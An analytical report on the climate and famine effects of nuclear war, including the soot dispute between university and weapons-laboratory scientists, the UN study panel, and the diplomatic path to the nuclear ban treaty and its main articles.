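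Soot in the stratosphere reduces sunlight over the whole planet. The land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall declines. Eos, an earth science magazine, reported model results for a war between the United States and Russia. In the model, temperatures fell to almost 10°C below normal after two or three years, surface sunlight fell by about 75 per cent, and rainfall fell by about 58 per cent.

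The hot, smoky stratosphere also loses ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground once the smoke thins. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reviews simulations in which 5 Tg of soot destroys 20 to 40 per cent of the world's ozone, and 150 Tg destroys about 75 per cent at the peak.

Crops then fail because of cold, drought and dim light. Whether people starve depends on how much food they have stored, what they feed to animals and whether countries keep trading.

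### The famine estimates

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University in the United States published the first estimates to follow this chain to food supplies from both land and sea, for wars of very different sizes. The scientists put soot into a climate model and fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries. They then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war, once stored food had run out. The estimates below assume that international trade in food stops and that people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock.

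| Soot (Tg) | War | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | People killed directly | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India–Pakistan | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | India–Pakistan | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1,426 million |
| 37 | India–Pakistan | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2,081 million |
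| 47 | India–Pakistan | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2,512 million |
| 150 | United States and allies–Russia, with attacks on China | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5,341 million |

In the smallest war scenario, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons on each other's cities, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and kill 27 million people. The fires send up 5 Tg of soot, or 50,000 tonnes per weapon. Temperatures over the world's cropland fall by up to 1.5°C. Calories from the main crops fall by an average of 7 per cent over five years, a larger drop than any in UN records since 1961.

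If people keep feeding their livestock as before, the world's food supply in the second year is 8.2 per cent smaller. The average falls from 2,855 calories per person a day to about 2,620, still well above the 1,911 that the team took as the minimum for survival. If people instead eat half of the grain meant for livestock, they have 13.5 per cent more food than before the war.

In the smallest war scenario, 255 million people go without food in a world that has enough, because the model stops trade and countries that import much of their food cannot feed themselves. The team calculated that stopping trade in a year of normal harvests would leave about 5 per cent of the world's population, some 350 million people, without enough food. That is more than in the war scenario, where people eat some of the grain normally fed to animals. The assumption that trade stops has some basis, since governments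 have banned food exports in much milder crises. But it means that the famine estimate for the smallest war depends more on a guess about politics than on the climate.

In the largest war, the 150 Tg scenario, the change in climate would cut the food supply by 77 per cent, to about 650 calories per person a day, so people would starve even if they shared everything equally. In the 47 Tg scenario, the world could still feed everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across borders, though that is hard to imagine after a nuclear war. Somewhere between the two scenarios, even these measures stop being enough.

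The estimates support the claim that bystanders would suffer, in some cases more than the countries at war. If a war in South Asia produced 27 Tg of soot and livestock farming continued as usual, Russia would lose 83 per cent of its food and China 64 per cent. India would lose 2 per cent and Pakistan would gain 18 per cent, because the cooling would do the most damage in the north. These figures exclude the destruction in India and Pakistan. Australia and New Zealand do comparatively well in every scenario.

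The death tolls may be too high. The Rutgers-led team did not model farmers switching to hardier crops, or foods that need little or no sunlight. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, by a different group, describes balanced diets made from such foods for the 150 Tg case. The larger scenarios also assume the use of 500 weapons, more than India and Pakistan have between them, or 4,400, about 45 per cent of all the warheads in military stockpiles. But the Rutgers-led team also left out ultraviolet damage, radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would make hunger worse.

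### The dispute over soot

All of these results start from an assumed mass of soot high in the atmosphere, and that assumption is where critics have concentrated. The mass is a product of several quantities:

soot aloft = weapons × area burned per weapon × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that gets above the weather

If each of the last four quantities could be half or double its best estimate, the answer could be 16 times too high or too low, because the errors multiply.

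Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) modelled the smallest war scenario in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They work at Los Alamos, one of the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the smoke instead of assuming how much soot would rise. The simulated fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, about three-quarters of the usual figure, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather removes it. The resulting cooling was much smaller than in earlier studies, statistically significant only in the first five years, and mostly in the far north.

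They also ran their climate model starting with the usual 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere, and got roughly the same cooling as other groups. The two camps therefore agree fairly well on how soot at that height would affect the climate, but disagree about how much of it the fires would send there.

Alan Robock of Rutgers and his colleagues objected that the simulated area had too little fuel and too much wind, that the simulation stopped too soon, and that it omitted the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, which helps lift smoke. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel, defended the wind speed and the length of the run, and agreed that the effect of condensation needed more research. They conceded that their simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in the centres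 of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

A simulation without a firestorm can't show what a firestorm would do, so the Los Alamos result depends on the claim that concrete cities don't produce them. Of the two cities bombed with nuclear weapons, Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two camps, also attributes their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

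Later work has narrowed the dispute only a little. Scientists at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, found in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) that soot from a regional war would affect the climate for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations, but they reported large uncertainties about the smoke. *COMBUST* (2025) replaces a guess about fuel with data by mapping the burnable mass of buildings across the mainland United States, but it does not cover South Asia.

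Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, simulated a war between the United States and Russia that produced far less soot than the standard 150 Tg. They put between 12 and 24 Tg into a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for this purpose before. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed low and disappeared within a year. The rest cooled the climate for more than a decade, which supports the older studies. With 12 Tg, however, the world was about 0.4°C colder than normal in the first two months, then briefly about 0.4°C warmer than normal in the first summer, before the long cooling set in. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg more than tripled the cooling in years 6 to 15, because a larger share of it rose high enough to last.

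The US Congress had meanwhile asked for an independent review. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) ran no models and did not choose between the camps. The committee found that uncertainty accumulates along the causal chain and is greatest at the start, in the fires and their smoke, and at the end, in how societies would react. It proposed four standard war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations. The largest uses less than half as many weapons as the 150 Tg scenario. The committee also asked for projects in which different groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists have done for decades.

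### Who pays for the answers

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly find that a nuclear war would cool the planet severely, while scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross, a historian, thinks the laboratories have an interest in the outcome of this debate. If a successful first strike would starve the attacker's own country, a strategy that relies on being able to strike first makes less sense, and so does some of the spending on it. He also complains that the laboratories do not collaborate with university scientists, who learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and publications.

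The pattern is real, but it doesn't show who is right. The university scientists have a sponsor too. *New investigations into human and environmental impacts from nuclear war using WACCM* (Bardeen, Toon and colleagues, 2019) credits the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, with funding Robock and Toon's research. The agency that oversees the weapons laboratories paid for the National Academies review, which did not endorse the laboratories' conclusions. Readers can use the funding to decide whose assumptions to check, but they still need evidence on how concrete cities burn.

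A more practical problem for states without nuclear weapons is secrecy. Anyone with a good climate model can study the later steps, as the Canadian work shows, but the early steps depend on weapon effects and war plans, and the possessors keep much of that information secret. Even the National Academies committee needed access to classified material to assess how the laboratories model the smoke. Other governments could at least measure the fuel in their own cities without classified information.

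The ban treaty's members created their own Scientific Advisory Group at their first meeting in 2022. *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Kawasaki 2026), a Japanese campaigner's preview of the treaty's review conference, reports that the group has worked on the human effects of nuclear use and on questions about the treaty itself. The conference was due to redefine the group's role and replace its members. The day before it ended on 4 December 2026, IPPNW urged governments to renew the group's mandate and keep health experts on it. States with nuclear weapons cannot veto the group's advice, but because they have no say in it, they can easily dismiss it as the science of one side.

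### The UN panel

A study by the United Nations is harder to dismiss, and the last comparable one dates from 1988. Ireland and New Zealand, both members of the ban treaty, introduced a resolution for a new one with a coalition of 48 countries, according to the Program on Science and Global Security's *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations* (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reports that the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution on 1 November 2024 by 144 votes to three, with France, Russia and Britain against. The United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea abstained. China voted in favour, as did eight NATO members, the British association UNA-UK notes. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December.

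The opponents' reasons can't be determined from the votes, but some are easy to see. A UN finding that a regional nuclear war would starve people in countries outside it would help the campaign against deterrence. The text also wasn't neutral, since the UN General Assembly used it to reaffirm that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the most effective guarantee against nuclear war. Scientists disagree about whether 100 explosions would cause a famine, which weakens another argument a government could make, that it already knows nuclear war would be a disaster and needs no panel to confirm it. China supported the study, although it had as much reason as the other nuclear-armed states to protect its arsenal.

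UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* sets out the panel's mandate. The Secretary-General appointed its twenty-one experts, who serve as individuals, in July 2025. They are to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later and from the local to the planetary scale, and must report to the General Assembly in 2027. They will cover radiation, which the American review did not. In November 2026 Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, a collection of papers from a scientists' organisation, still described the panel's assessment as work in progress.

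The panel includes people from both sides of the soot dispute. TWAS, an academy for scientists from developing countries, reports that the chair is Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist and former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* describes another member, Manvendra Dubey, who works at Los Alamos. In 2023 Dubey told the National Academies committee that scientists needed to be "very even handed" on the subject, which Ross reads as a preference for milder estimates.

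Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, is the panel's co-deputy chair. At its first meeting, in September 2025, he said he hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). No study described here supports that claim, and even in the 150 Tg scenario more than a billion people would still have food. Saying this before the panel had begun its work was unfortunate, because the panel's value to non-possessors depends on how hard it is for possessors to call it biased. The General Assembly has since chosen a similar format for AI, a panel of 40 experts whose terms began in February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

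### What a model can say about a threshold

Models can estimate the probable consequences of a given number of explosions on given cities, and better data on fuel and fires could also show how much confidence to place in those estimates. Modelling has not revealed a natural threshold at which catastrophe begins. Across the five India–Pakistan scenarios, the famine figure rises steadily with the amount of soot and works out at between 51 and 58 million people per teragram (Tg). The Rutgers-led team concluded that more than 5 Tg would cause mass food shortages in almost all countries, but 5 Tg was the smallest case it ran.

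Somebody therefore has to decide how many deaths are too many, and whether deaths in countries outside the war should count for more because those countries had no part in the decision to fight. Climate science can't answer either question. Supporters of the ban who think destroying even one city is unacceptable rely on the relief studies and a moral view, so their position holds even if Los Alamos is right about soot.

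They also have to decide what to do while scientists disagree. Someone who gives the famine estimate for the smallest war only a 10 per cent chance of being right should still expect about 25 million deaths from hunger, almost as many as the explosions would cause. Whether a one-in-ten chance is enough to act on depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Nuclear-armed states tend to put it on those who predict famine, while states without nuclear weapons tend to put it on the states that have them.

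The models help compare the risks of deterrence with the risks of doing without it by estimating *N*, the number of people a nuclear war would kill. For the smallest war, *N* is 27 million if no famine follows and 282 million if the Rutgers-led estimate is right. None of these studies estimates *p*, the yearly chance that the war happens.

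## The diplomatic record from 2010 to the treaty: conferences, votes and text

In May 2010 the NPT review conference, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, expressed by consensus its "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". In July 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that prohibits the weapons, and none of the five took part. Between those dates, supporters of the humanitarian initiative built a majority, first for a description of the danger and then for a legal ban, and moved the talks to a forum where a majority was enough to adopt a treaty.

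### A statement that 159 states signed

*The story so far* describes the 2010 sentence as a first for an NPT final document, and says the states behind it wanted to turn the NPT debate away from deterrence and strategic stability and towards the effects of nuclear violence. The idea was much older, as the NPT's preamble refers to the "devastation that would be visited upon all mankind" by a nuclear war. But the nuclear-weapon states had now agreed to a new statement of it, so they could not easily dismiss the subject as unrelated to the treaty.

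Groups of states then read out joint statements on the subject at UN and NPT meetings. Switzerland spoke for the first group, of 16 states, in 2012, and South Africa spoke for 80 states in April 2013. Support rose to 125 states in October 2013, 155 in 2014 and 159 at the NPT review conference of April 2015. The last three figures come from an article by Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who helped to design the process, in *The human cost of nuclear weapons* (2015), an issue of the Red Cross committee's journal.

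American allies had difficulty with the statement that nuclear weapons must never be used again "under any circumstances", because deterrence relies on a threat to use them in some circumstances. Japan signed the statement in October 2013 only after an intense debate at home. A few days later, Australia announced an alternative statement, which 17 states supported, most of them allies of the United States.

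The NPT Briefing Book's *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) contains the 2015 versions of both texts. Australia's group wrote that "nuclear war must never occur". A believer in deterrence can accept that, because deterrence is meant to prevent nuclear war. The group also held that the weapons could be eliminated only by engaging the states that have them, and that there were "no short cuts". Its text lists 26 states, four of which (Finland, Georgia, Iceland and Japan) had also signed the other statement.

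Signing a joint statement commits a government to very little. The 159 signatories included Japan and the NATO members Denmark, Iceland and Norway, none of which has joined the ban treaty, and the treaty today has fewer than half as many members as the statement had signatories. The signatures are good evidence that most governments wanted to talk about nuclear weapons in humanitarian terms, but poor evidence of how many wanted a ban.

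### Three conferences in 21 months

The conferences provided the initiative's evidence and, in stages, its aim. Each host wrote a non-binding chair's summary, which the participants did not negotiate.

| Conference | States attending | New on the agenda | Where the chair's summary pointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, 4–5 March 2013 | 127 | Immediate and longer-term harm, and relief | Further discussion, with no mention of a treaty |
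| Nayarit, 13–14 February 2014 | 146 | Accidents, near misses and cyber-attack | Negotiations on a legally binding instrument, within a set time |
| Vienna, 8–9 December 2014 | 158 | Victims of nuclear testing, war plans, law and ethics | An unacceptable risk and a gap in the law, with states divided over the remedy |

Norway deliberately limited the Oslo conference to facts. Experts described what a nuclear detonation would do and what relief agencies could manage afterwards. The foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, concluded that no state or international body was likely to cope with the immediate emergency, that past use and testing had shown devastating effects, and that those effects would cross borders. In the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chair's summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), he welcomed Mexico's offer of a second meeting and proposed nothing else.

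Schmitt reported in *Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use Discussed* that most states in Oslo called elimination the only way to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. These included Germany and Turkey, which host American bombs, and India, which has its own. Supporters and opponents of a ban therefore shared the goal but disagreed about who had to act first and whether the rest should wait. Schmitt also wrote that 127 countries had "concluded" that nobody could prepare adequately for nuclear use, though strictly this was the chair's conclusion. Conference hosts benefited considerably when readers took one government's summary for the view of all participants.

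Mexico used that freedom at Nayarit to give a whole session to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and to add the question of risk, which the Oslo conference had not covered. The British institute Chatham House presented a study of sixteen occasions when states had come close to using nuclear weapons. The journalist Eric Schlosser described a near-disaster at a missile silo in Arkansas, and Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, explained how targeting and alert procedures could go wrong. Kmentt's ICRC article reports that many participants understood for the first time how often luck had prevented a disaster.

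These cases show that errors happen even in well-run nuclear forces. They aren't enough to estimate the yearly probability of an explosion, because nobody can tell how close each one came to causing one. The chair went beyond this evidence when he said that the risk of use was "growing globally". He also suggested that more countries were deploying more weapons at higher readiness, although the world's total stockpile had fallen far since the Cold War.

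Nearly eighty delegations made statements at Nayarit, and many complained about the lack of progress on disarmament. The chair, Mexico's deputy foreign minister Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, then argued that weapons had in the past been eliminated after states outlawed them, an appeal to precedents such as landmines. He called for a diplomatic process with a timetable, a suitable forum and a clear framework, and declared Nayarit "a point of no return". Campaigners were delighted, and Article 36's *Nayarit* (2014) treated his list as the agenda for the next meeting, in Vienna, which it called on to start a process to ban the weapons.

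The umbrella states complained that the summary ignored their views. Kmentt concedes that it gave Mexico's reading of the prevailing opinion and didn't represent a consensus. Austria was the next host. American allies wanted assurances that the Vienna conference would not launch negotiations, while campaigners insisted that it should. Austria gave the allies that assurance, promised to reflect all views, and presented the conference as preparation for the 2015 NPT review.

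Vienna drew almost 900 people and had a broader scope than earlier meetings, according to *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet* (Reif, 2015). People from Australia, the Marshall Islands and Utah described what nuclear testing had done to them. One presentation simulated the explosion of a 200-kiloton weapon at Aviano, an air base in northern Italy where the United States keeps nuclear bombs. Under past weather patterns, the simulated fallout spread over large parts of Europe within a few days. This is useful evidence for the claim that bystanders would suffer, because it does not depend on the disputed behaviour of soot, but it does not show how many people the fallout would harm.

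The conference also took up law and morality. Nobuo Hayashi, of the University of Oslo, proposed judging nuclear weapons as people judge torture, by the nature of the act and not only by its results. A Vatican paper held that nuclear deterrence could no longer count as a policy that "stands firmly on moral ground". This was a considerable shift for the Catholic Church, and it gave the campaign an argument that did not depend on estimates of risk.

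### How the findings hardened

The three conference summaries differ in how firmly they rule out adequate relief after a nuclear detonation. At Oslo the chair thought it unlikely that anyone could respond adequately, and said that it "might not be possible" to create the capacity. The Nayarit summary stated as "a fact" that no one could, and said that creating the capacity "would not be possible". The Vienna summary, Austria's *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), was a little more careful, holding that such capacity was unlikely ever to exist but that coordinated preparation might still be useful, for example after a terrorist attack with an improvised device.

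At Nayarit, UNIDIR presented its study of UN relief, and this new research explains some of the change. But the study supported "unlikely" better than "impossible". The firmer wording helped the argument for a ban, which depends on prevention being the only protection.

In the Vienna summary, the chair wrote that even if the probability of a nuclear explosion is low, the catastrophic consequences make the risk "unacceptable". This claim was central to the dispute, and he listed it among the conference's key conclusions, next to findings about radiation and health. It is a different kind of judgement from those findings because it weighs a danger without considering what deterrence might prevent. Elsewhere, the summary recorded that some delegations wanted to take the security environment into account and preferred to proceed step by step.

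The chair's third finding was that no comprehensive legal norm universally prohibited the possession, transfer, production and use of nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice had said much the same about their use in 1996, which had reassured the nuclear-weapon states. Austria now presented the lack of a prohibition as a problem to fix.

### The Humanitarian Pledge

Because Austria had promised a balanced summary, it put its own conclusions in a second document, the Austrian Pledge, which it read out "solely in her national capacity". The Pledge called on NPT members to find "effective measures to fill the legal gap" that had left nuclear weapons without a ban. Austria also promised to work with others to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" the weapons, a phrase that sums up the theory behind the ban.

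The pledge was cleverly drafted. It took the phrase "effective measures" from Article VI of the NPT, so a state that endorsed it could say that it was carrying out an existing duty. It also specified no treaty, forum or date, so governments could sign it while they still disagreed about all three.

More than 70 states had endorsed the Austrian Pledge by the time the 2015 NPT review conference opened. The number rose to 109 during the four-week conference and to 120 by the middle of the year. Austria renamed it the Humanitarian Pledge in May 2015 because it was no longer one country's pledge. A United Nations list of draft resolutions shows that the pledge had become a separate General Assembly text by late 2016.

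Kmentt attributes the jump during the conference to frustration. Over eighty delegations had raised the humanitarian impact in their national statements, and a group of fifteen states, including Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico and Sweden, had made recommendations based on the three conferences. The nuclear-weapon states rejected them. When formal talks failed, the president of the conference moved a small group of delegations to Algeria's mission in New York, then stopped those talks with two days left. She wrote a final text that many states without nuclear weapons thought far too weak on disarmament. They never had to decide whether to accept it, because the United States, Britain and Canada rejected it over the Middle East.

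Frustration is a plausible explanation, but Austria was also collecting signatures throughout, which was easier with nearly every government present. The failure helped the campaign either way. Kmentt reports that many civil-society groups called the pledge the conference's real outcome.

### Leaving consensus behind

By the summer of 2015 the supporters had a large coalition but no forum that could act. The Conference on Disarmament, with only 65 members, was still deadlocked under its consensus rule. The UN Disarmament Commission was open to every UN member, but it also worked by consensus and had agreed on no substantive recommendation since 1999. Kmentt's ICRC article says this arrangement gave the nuclear-weapon states "full procedural control", because they could block any development they disliked.

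In December 2015 the General Assembly created its second open-ended working group on disarmament, which, like the first in 2012, was open to all UN members. SIPRI traces the idea for the second group to the failed NPT conference earlier that year. The group was to discuss measures that could advance multilateral negotiations. It met in Geneva in 2016 without the nuclear-armed states, and participants argued over whether the next step should be a ban, a full convention with rules for dismantling arsenals, or a set of smaller measures.

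In August 2016 Australia refused to let the group's report pass by consensus and asked for a vote. Under the consensus rule, Australia's objection would have blocked the report, but this group could decide by vote. It adopted the report by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. The report recommended that the Assembly convene negotiations in 2017.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa took that recommendation to the Assembly's disarmament committee, which approved their resolution on 27 October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Arms Control Today's *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* described aggressive lobbying against it by four nuclear-weapon states. The full Assembly approved the resolution on 23 December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions, according to the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament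 negotiations* (2016).

Ten fewer states voted yes in December than in October, but fewer also voted no, and the number that did not vote doubled from 16 to 32. Supporters made up 76 per cent of the states voting yes or no both times, so the drop does not show that support was slipping.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *UN First Committee passes resolutions to advance nuclear disarmament and FMCT* (2016) gives the main clauses of the mandate. The conference was to negotiate "a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons, leading towards their total elimination". It would meet in New York from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017, a total of 22 working days, and follow the General Assembly's rules of procedure unless it agreed otherwise. Those rules allow voting, so no single state could block the text.

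A draft of the resolution cited Article 11 of the UN Charter, which allows the General Assembly to consider disarmament and make recommendations about it. The Assembly could not oblige any state to attend the negotiations or sign a treaty.

### What majority voting gained and cost

*The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, a policy brief (Kmentt 2021), sets out the case for going ahead without the nuclear-armed states. States without nuclear weapons could not dismantle anyone's warheads or bring the test-ban treaty into force. A prohibition was the only potentially transformative step they could take by themselves. It also suited their view of the problem, because a majority could write a rule with no exceptions for powerful states, whereas the NPT makes exceptions for five.

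Germany told the working group in February 2016 that effective disarmament could not realistically advance without the states that have the weapons. Kmentt calls this argument circular, because those states refuse to join on the grounds that the treaty will not eliminate any weapons, and it will not eliminate any because they refuse to join. He is right about governments that give ineffectiveness as their reason for refusing, but Germany's point can be made without circular reasoning. If nuclear-armed states keep their weapons because they fear one another, they will stay out of any ban, however effective they think it would be, and a treaty they did not help to write gives them another reason to stay out.

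The choice also shaped the treaty's content. At Vienna, most delegations had wanted to pursue elimination within an agreed legal framework, and had mentioned a comprehensive nuclear weapons convention. That would need detailed rules for dismantling warheads and inspecting the work, and only the nuclear-armed states know enough to write many of them. States negotiating without them could write a prohibition much more easily than a disarmament plan. The words "leading towards" in the mandate reflect that decision.

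Reif (2016), in *Controversial Nuclear Ban Talks to Begin*, reported that a few months before the conference it was still unclear how long the talks would last, what the treaty would contain and how many states under a nuclear umbrella would take part. Very few of those states did, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member to negotiate. The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

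The treaty looks almost uncontested in the final tally only because most of its opponents were absent. The October 2016 vote, 123 to 38, better shows where governments stood. Supporters kept their majority together through the drafting, which was an achievement, but they won over hardly anyone after that vote.

### What Article 1 forbids

The treaty is short. Its text, in the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), opens with seven prohibitions that apply "never under any circumstances", a close echo of the joint statements. A member may not:

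- develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons;
- transfer the weapons, or control over them, to anyone;
- receive the weapons, or control over them;
- use them or threaten to use them;
- assist, encourage or induce anyone to do something that the treaty prohibits;
- seek or receive such assistance;
- allow anyone to station, install or deploy nuclear weapons on its territory.

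Most of the first three items repeat what non-nuclear states had already promised in the NPT. The rest is largely new. The NPT does not ban the use of nuclear weapons, and the new treaty's ban on threatening to use them is aimed at deterrence, which depends on such threats. The clause on stationing would end nuclear sharing in any country that joined.

The clause on assistance is the broadest and least definite. An ally that helped plan nuclear strikes would clearly break it, but it is less clear whether staying in NATO would, since the treaty doesn't mention alliances. One could argue that membership itself encourages the possession of nuclear weapons, or that a state can belong to NATO and renounce its nuclear protection. Article 1 doesn't mention financing either, so whether a bank loan to a missile manufacturer counts as assistance depends on how each member reads the clause. This matters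 for the theory that stigma works partly through investors.

### Two ways in for a possessor

Every new member must declare within 30 days whether it has or once had nuclear weapons, and whether it hosts another state's. Article 4 gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join the treaty.

In the first, the state destroys its weapons and closes or converts its weapons facilities before the treaty takes effect for it. It must then cooperate with a "competent international authority" that checks whether the programme has been eliminated. This route covers only states that had weapons after 7 July 2017, the day the treaty was adopted. South Africa gave up its small arsenal around 1990, so it joined as an ordinary member in 2019.

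In the second, the state joins and then disarms. It must immediately take its weapons off operational status and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them. It negotiates the plan with the international authority, which passes it to the treaty's members for approval. The drafters left the deadline for destruction to the members' first meeting, which in 2022 set it at ten years.

A country that hosts another state's nuclear weapons can also join first and have them removed afterwards. Removal must be prompt, and the members have set a 90-day limit.

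The second route is the closest that non-possessors have come to writing into law their claim to a say in disarmament. The NPT lets five states decide for themselves how and when to disarm, whereas Article 4 would let countries such as Samoa and Costa Rica vote on whether a possessor's timetable was good enough. But they would have that power only over a state that had agreed to it, and it is hard to see why a possessor would accept their supervision when it could disarm by agreement with its rivals. Article 4 would be more useful to a government that had already decided to give up its weapons and wanted to convince others that it had.

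### Victims and new members

Unlike earlier nuclear treaties, the treaty addresses people already harmed by the weapons, in Articles 6 and 7. A member must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction affected by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and must take steps to clean up contaminated land. Other members must help if they are able to.

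This puts the first duty on the victims' own governments. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its bombs, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested theirs, have accepted legal obligations for damage that other countries did. The drafters tried to soften this by leaving other states' duties under international law untouched in Article 6 and by giving any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons a responsibility to assist the affected countries in Article 7. No such state has joined, so no member currently has that responsibility. Kawasaki reports that in September 2026 members were still discussing a draft outline for an international trust fund.

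Article 12 obliges each member to encourage other states to join, "with the goal of universal adherence". Supporters call this universalisation. The obligation gives officials a legal reason to raise the treaty with allies who would prefer not to discuss it.

The drafters applied lessons from older treaties to the ban's procedural rules. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and a few of them have held it up for three decades. The ban needed ratification by any 50 states. Honduras was the fiftieth to ratify, on 24 October 2020, and the treaty took effect 90 days later. Two-thirds of the members can adopt an amendment, and no group of them has a veto like the one the five nuclear-weapon states hold over changes to the NPT.

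### Whom it binds

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. By Kawasaki's count, the ban treaty bound 75 states in September 2026, and another 25 had signed but not ratified it. Until they decide whether to join, signatories have the much weaker duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. States that have neither signed nor joined, including all nine states that possess nuclear weapons, have no obligations under it.

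The treaty binds its members fairly strictly. They cannot attach reservations, so no government can join and exempt itself from, say, the clause on assistance. A member may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. If it is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. This last rule is meant to stop a state from leaving to acquire weapons during a war.

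Article 18 has caused some unease among supporters of the NPT. Under it, members keep their obligations under existing agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty", which critics read as placing the ban above the NPT. In practice the two treaties have little to conflict over, since a state can obey every prohibition in the ban and every NPT rule for non-nuclear states. The clause has more effect on military alliances, because a member could not defend its part in nuclear planning by citing a promise to an ally.

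### Could it become law for objectors?

Supporters who hope that the prohibition will become customary law can cite the International Court of Justice's 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf. The court accepted that a treaty rule could become customary law if state practice was extensive and nearly uniform, and if that practice included the states whose interests the rule specially affected.

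The two sides differ over that condition. Possessors can say that a rule about nuclear weapons specially affects the countries that have them, so it cannot become custom while all nine reject it. On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. Non-possessors can answer that the rule affects potential victims at least as much, and that a country whose harvest would fail after someone else's nuclear war has a special interest in whether anyone may start one. This is again the argument for standing, now in legal form, and it has some force. But even if a court accepted it, the possessors' practice would still count, and all of that practice contradicts the rule.

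A second obstacle is the persistent objector rule, under which a state that objects openly and consistently while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it. The nuclear-armed states have been careful to keep objecting, which suggests that their lawyers take the possibility of a binding custom at least somewhat seriously. The exception is a peremptory norm, such as the ban on genocide or torture, from which no state may exempt itself. The comparison with torture at Vienna suggested such a norm for nuclear weapons, but it would need recognition by the international community of states as a whole, and the treaty's 75 members fall far short of that.

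The supporters' documents also count against any claim that a customary ban existed before the treaty. In 2014 the supporters said publicly that there was a legal gap, and more than a hundred governments promised to help fill it. They could still argue that a particular use of nuclear weapons would break the existing law of war, which binds everyone. That argument is stronger than the one from custom and does not depend on the ban treaty.

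### The dispute over verification

The most technical criticism of the treaty is that it does too little to detect cheating. One part of this criticism concerns states that have never had nuclear weapons, and depends on the difference between two kinds of agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, the NPT's standard, lets inspectors check a country's nuclear material, and in practice they concentrate on what the country has declared. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme under such an agreement, the agency devised the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared activities.

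Article 3 of the ban treaty requires only the older comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Critics say that a treaty written in 2017 should have required the Additional Protocol too, and that states refusing the protocol can now point to a second treaty that doesn't require it.

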